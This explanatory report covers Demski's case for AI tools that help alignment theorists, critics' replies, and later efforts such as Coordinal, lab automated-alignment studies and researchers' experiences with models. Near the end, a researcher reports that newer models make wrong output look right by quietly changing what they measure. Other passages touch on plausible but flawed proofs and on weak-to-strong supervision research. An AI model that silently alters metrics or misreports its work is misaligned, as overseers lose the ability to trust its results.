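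Demski had seen a small version of this on Discord. A developer tried a tool that was supposed to build a whole application from a single prompt and said it was like magic, but lost enthusiasm over the next few hours. The tool seemed to be optimised for the simple examples that people try first. Demski expected future tools to keep people impressed for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, without really getting better at unfamiliar work.

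The critic also questioned whether AI tools would help safety more than capabilities. Some do, such as JargonBot on the forum LessWrong, which helps safety researchers slightly and people building dangerous AI hardly at all. But the critic thought the main obstacle to superintelligence was the lack of an ability to form coherent, correct understandings of complicated subjects, which is very nearly what Demski wanted to improve by reducing slop. On this view, each day gained for safety would bring the danger a day closer, and safety researchers could get the same benefit by doing nothing for six months while AI improved.

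A different commenter, who was trying to reconstruct Demski's view, had in mind work that saves safety researchers three days for each day it brings the danger closer. Demski gave no figure. In the invented schedule used earlier, safety research needs 1,000 days and the danger is 900 days away. If each unit of work against slop saves safety researchers three days and brings the danger one day closer, 50 units close the gap, because both dates move to day 850. At two days for one, closing it takes 100 units and both dates move to day 800. At one for one, the gap remains 100 days however much work anyone does.

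Demski answered the critic by imagining all the tasks people might want from an AI as a landscape, with easy tasks in the centre and hard ones further out. A model that handles unfamiliar problems badly has a cliff at the edge of its abilities. People see it do well on everything they can easily test and assume it will do well beyond the edge too. The model's predictions of its own performance may contain the same error. Better methods would turn the cliff into a gentle slope, giving people more warning. Demski accepted that these methods would probably also make AI's abilities grow a lot faster.

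The critic answered that if a superintelligence has to be good at unfamiliar problems, companies will have to solve this anyway. The time between solving it and building a superintelligence would be about the same whether they solved it tomorrow or in 20 years, unless some other current obstacle would be gone by then. A shortage of computing power was an obvious candidate, but the critic thought there was already more than enough. This is a good argument against hoping to gain time by working on slop early, but it is weaker against Demski's worry about the companies' decisions before then, when they may rely on a model that still has cliffs.

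The ratio of safety benefit to capabilities benefit probably also varies among the properties Demski wants. If a model becomes better at unfamiliar problems, capabilities researchers benefit about as much as anyone. A model that merely reports failure instead of offering a bad proof hasn't become any better at proving things, but the warning helps a theorist, who might otherwise spend a week looking for the error, more than an engineer, who can run the code and see it fail. So the fourth property, knowing the limits of its knowledge, looks the most likely to favour safety. We can't tell how much from Demski's experience with o1, because he didn't report how many of each model's proofs were wrong. o1 may have made fewer mistakes than Claude 3.5, even if the remaining ones were harder to find.

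The critic also objected that it might not help if AI assistants said "I don't know" instead of giving convincing nonsense. The critic argued that aligning a superintelligence is harder than building one, partly because builders can use trial and error. People will therefore be able to build one before they can align it, and how the assistants of the time fail will hardly matter. People can also fool themselves without an AI's help. The critic thought that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, already wrongly believed he had solved alignment.

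Demski called this a significant point. In the invented schedule, slop might convince a company on day 700 that it has solved alignment, so it builds a superintelligence on day 900 without hesitation. With an honest model, the company would know on day 900 that it needed another 100 days, but this helps only if it then waits. Demski conceded that if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed, it is a bad idea to share with them almost any insight that advances capabilities. Yet he also justified sharing by assuming that they would race ahead whatever outsiders did. His case therefore depends on companies ignoring warnings from other people but stopping when their own model warns that they aren't ready.

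## Tools built since 2024 and what theoretical researchers report

In April 2024, Demski was keen to try the chatbot from AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website about AI risk also known as Stampy. The chatbot fetched passages for its answers from a library that covered LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, the Alignment Forum, technical papers and Arbital, an older site with long explanatory articles.

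A commenter on *LLMs for Alignment Research* sent Demski a link to a version of a chatbot that let researchers choose the model, including Claude, and write their own system prompt (the instructions a model gets before a conversation starts). The link was private because outsiders could have run up the project's bills. Demski had no system prompt he was happy with. He thought such a tool should come with its own, perhaps several, because learning a subject and trying to extend it require different kinds of help. He did not say in the comments whether the chatbot was useful to him.

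### Building tools for researchers

Jacques Thibodeau, an independent alignment researcher, had helped build Stampy's library and had talked to Demski at length about his ideas. By 2024 he was developing an Alignment Research Assistant, which he hoped would eventually make alignment researchers 10 to 100 times as productive during the last year before AI became an existential danger. The features he planned were more modest. A model would occasionally look through a researcher's project and suggest something useful in a side chat, but not so often that it broke the researcher's concentration. Other tools would extract findings from new papers or supply ready-made code for experiments. In July 2024 Thibodeau helped run a weekend hackathon to build such tools, with $2,000 in prizes. One of the problems he set was how to steer researchers towards better projects, since working faster doesn't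 help if the project is the wrong one.

Wentworth had explained in 2023 why he expected most tools of this kind to fail. He imagined a start-up that made products for biology labs but whose founders had never worked in one, and guessed that their inexperience would cut the chance of a really useful product by a factor of about ten. He wrote that most people who wanted to build AI tools for alignment had almost no experience with its hard problems and usually took up tool-building to avoid them, so they would speed up the wrong things.

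Programming an experiment took Wentworth hours or days, but working out which experiment was worth doing took weeks or months. If he spent 30 days thinking and two programming, a tool that did all the programming instantly would make him about 7% faster. A theorem prover could show that his definitions wouldn't let him prove what he wanted, but not how close they were. He expected a model fine-tuned to turn loose ideas into definitions to produce arbitrary results, because whoever chose the training examples wouldn't know what a good definition looks like.

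Demski's plan to pair engineers with researchers partly answers this objection, since the researcher would supply the missing judgement. But Wentworth doubted that an expert adviser was enough and thought the expert had to be a full co-founder. He estimated that the number of people with more than a couple of years' experience on the hard problems was in the low dozens.

Thibodeau mostly agreed. He had already taken six months off from building tools to do research himself, and suspected that this was still too little. He planned to keep doing both so that he could learn what to build from his own difficulties. Another commenter found Wentworth's factor of ten too pessimistic and guessed that inexperience lowered the odds by 30 to 80%. The commenter noted that Google Scholar and Excel help many fields that their makers never worked in.

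### Coordinal Research

In early 2025 Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, a machine learning engineer with a doctorate in the field, founded Coordinal Research. In the pitch Thibodeau posted, the founders shared the motive of Demski's essay and wanted to stop capabilities researchers from adopting automation much faster than safety researchers. One of their tools would help a researcher turn an idea into a detailed plan with some starting code. Another would take a plan, read the background literature, run the experiments and write a report, for roughly $100 per project of reasonable size. They had collected more than 400 open questions in AI safety to try it on.

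To avoid helping capabilities research, the founders intended to keep the core software private, give access only to alignment researchers they had vetted, and publish only the results. This safeguard is simpler than Demski's because it works even if the tool's abilities are completely general. But it limits how many people the tool can help, and it doesn't restrict similar tools that other companies sell to everyone.

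Coordinal raised its first $10,000 through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, and $125,000 from an investor. The Long-Term Future Fund turned it down because it had applied as a for-profit company. Thibodeau and Mehta parted in October 2025, and Mehta carried on. Early in 2026 he spent about $30,000 on computing to improve his system's results on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, on a scale where 1 matches a reference solution. But a friend who was shown the finished app couldn't work out how to use it. In April a large funder declined to fund his $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and Mehta paused the organisation. Thibodeau has since explored a start-up to protect critical infrastructure from powerful AI.

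The funder's reason sounds like Wentworth's, but Mehta drew other lessons. He thought the leading AI companies build most tools of this kind anyway, and faster than an outsider can. Anthropic's Claude Code had made an early version of his own system redundant. His best result is also weak evidence that the system helps alignment in particular, since a system that does well on machine learning tasks is at least as useful for capabilities research.

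### Automated alignment research at the AI companies

The companies have had more success on problems they can score. Google DeepMind had engineers working on automated alignment research by 2025, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability it recovered. *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary of the study, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days, for about $18,000. Two human experts had recovered 23% in seven days.

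In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents beat experienced researchers' ideas for reducing faults such as deception. The agents' best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Another version of the study, more narrowly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), includes a warning that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Under the suggested arrangement, people would still choose what to measure, which is the part closest to Demski's work.

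All these projects relied on general-purpose models. None carried out Demski's main proposal, which was to train a model on corrections from conceptual researchers. One commenter on his post had begun something similar alone, recording their research, including code, mathematics and answers to questions, as training data for a future assistant.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. It is the nearest thing to an institution along the lines Demski suggested. It hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and combine theory with heavy automation. Its founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are still clearly worse at such judgements than the best researchers. They plan to bring experts together, give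 them many chances to make these judgements, and collect data from which models can learn to make them.

### Whether models had produced a new idea

In February 2025 Demski and Cole Wyeth, another alignment theorist, asked forum readers whether any language model had contributed an insight to science or mathematics that was not already available elsewhere. Wyeth expected the answer to be no. He had written that models had never proved a theorem anyone cared about, despite having memorised more than any human could. Demski thought a yes was plausible. He had heard about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work until a model suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist then searched for the idea online and didn't find it. Demski also cited an experiment in which a model combined scattered facts to infer one it hadn't been given. Researchers trained it only on the distances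 between an unnamed city and known cities, and it could then identify the city as Paris.

One candidate offered in the replies was a Google DeepMind system in which a model wrote millions of programs, a few of which produced a record-breaking solution to a combinatorics problem. Someone objected that the model was only one component of a larger search and had been specially trained for the purpose. In another case, three mathematicians credited models with suggesting a conjecture and finding a more elegant proof of it than their own. A commenter argued that mathematicians also produce many bad ideas and discard most of them, so if a model supplies ideas and a person selects among them, both deserve credit for what survives. Wyeth replied that the example changed his view slightly, but that the humans seemed to have proved the result first. He added that in his own research, models always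 felt almost useful but never became useful.

Wyeth had said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the test. Models have since met that standard. Aaron Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, named two favourites among the results that models had reached with seemingly minimal human involvement. One disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The other constructed a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which is roughly a consistent way of describing the sphere with complex-number coordinates. But mathematicians had stated both problems precisely long before any model worked on them, whereas theorists like Demski usually have to find the precise statement themselves.

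### Wentworth and Lorell's experience

In 2026, someone asked on a forum how far AI had got with agent foundations. Wentworth replied that his research partner, David Lorell, tried to delegate something to a model at least once a day on average. He said models worked best as an improved search engine, when the pair needed a fact that somebody had already established. Occasionally a model combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything novel, the models were almost always useless and strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. The pair were still testing the newest models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and had so far seen improvement only in what earlier models already did fairly well.

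By mid-2026 the models had nevertheless helped settle two of Wentworth and Lorell's own problems, for which the pair had offered bounties about a year earlier. Both concern natural latents, which are variables that capture just what the parts of a system have in common. Once you know such a variable, learning about one part gives you no further information about the others, and you can work out the variable even if any one part is missing.

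One was a conjecture that a certain kind of shared variable always exists. Grisha Pochuev, an independent researcher, found a counterexample. Wentworth and Lorell had offered $500 for a proof and less for a counterexample, depending on how much hope it left for similar conjectures, and Wentworth valued this one at $300. The other asked whether a natural latent that involves some randomness guarantees one that doesn't. Lorell proved that it does, using a model that wrote a long proof with many separate cases in the proof assistant Lean. Wentworth hadn't read the proof and hoped for a simpler one. A Lean proof can establish that the statement is true without helping a theorist much to understand why, and that understanding may matter more for this kind of research.

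Both successes depended on models and Lean together. Wentworth said the models didn't seem to think the way he does. They seemed to produce enormous numbers of bad attempts, and Lean made it practical to search through them for one that worked. The bounties supplied the definitions and the question, so people had already done what Demski considered the hard part.

Wentworth was spending most of his time on experiments that examine the inside of models. Since early 2026, Claude Code had written all the code he needed for them, and he could usually see from the graphs and tables if it had made a mistake. He still found its interpretations of the results and its suggestions for next steps mostly useless. Another researcher, who had the same experience with code, warned that newer models were getting better at making a wrong output look right, for instance by changing what they measured without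 reporting the change.

These reports come from two people who work together, and they include no record of how often each model succeeded. Still, Wentworth's account is more convincing than an enthusiast's would be. A year earlier he had written that heavy users of language models seemed to him to be mostly moving backwards, and he still avoids any use in which the model feels as if it is thinking with him or for him. In 2024, colleagues suggested that he might be bad at using the models, an explanation that commenters also raised for Demski's failures. He and Lorell invited one of these colleagues to watch a model fail at their programming, and the colleague concluded that their problems were harder than his own.

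### Comparison with mathematics and AI research

Pixton's account, from August 2026, is similar, although he works in a field with much firmer definitions. He used models often but doubted that they sped up his research by more than about 15%. By the formula behind Mukobi's story, a 15% speedup is equivalent to models doing 13% of his work instantly. They wrote code for examples and found relevant papers quickly, but those tasks had never taken much of his time. His own understanding of the mathematics limited his progress, and the models explained papers badly, either burying the important details or summarising until the result was wrong.

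Models were better at checking Pixton's ideas. If he wrote out a claim he was unsure about, a model might find a simple counterexample or a standard proof, and he could quickly tell whether it had. Models had more trouble with open-ended requests, such as finding a good formula for something, than with a statement to prove or disprove. Pixton once asked for a proof by a method he had chosen and got one in four steps. The first contained a small observation that was new to him. The other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications, and he spent several days on them before replacing them with his own argument. Demski had encountered the same kind of plausible but flawed proof in 2025.

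METR has tested judgement more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of how well models do tasks that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on work that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is close to the criticism Demski wanted from Claude.

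The difference may begin in training. Developers can automatically reward a model for correct code or a correct answer in mathematics, but they have no such signal for choosing a good research direction. Checking also matters when someone uses the model, because a low success rate is tolerable if the output is easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree. They think alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research, where people can train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again.

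If so, general progress in AI will tend to help capabilities research more, as Demski feared. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate describes a company's output, so it can't be compared directly with Pixton's 15%, which is a mathematician's impression of his own speed.

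A fair comparison would have theorists work on similar problems with and without a model, and have other experts judge the results without knowing which were produced with one. For now, the evidence on alignment theory comes from a few people describing their own work. Demski's account would be especially useful because he could compare today's models with those he complained about in 2024. A commenter on *LLMs for Alignment Research* asked him for an update a couple of years after he published it, but as of August 2026 he had not replied there.
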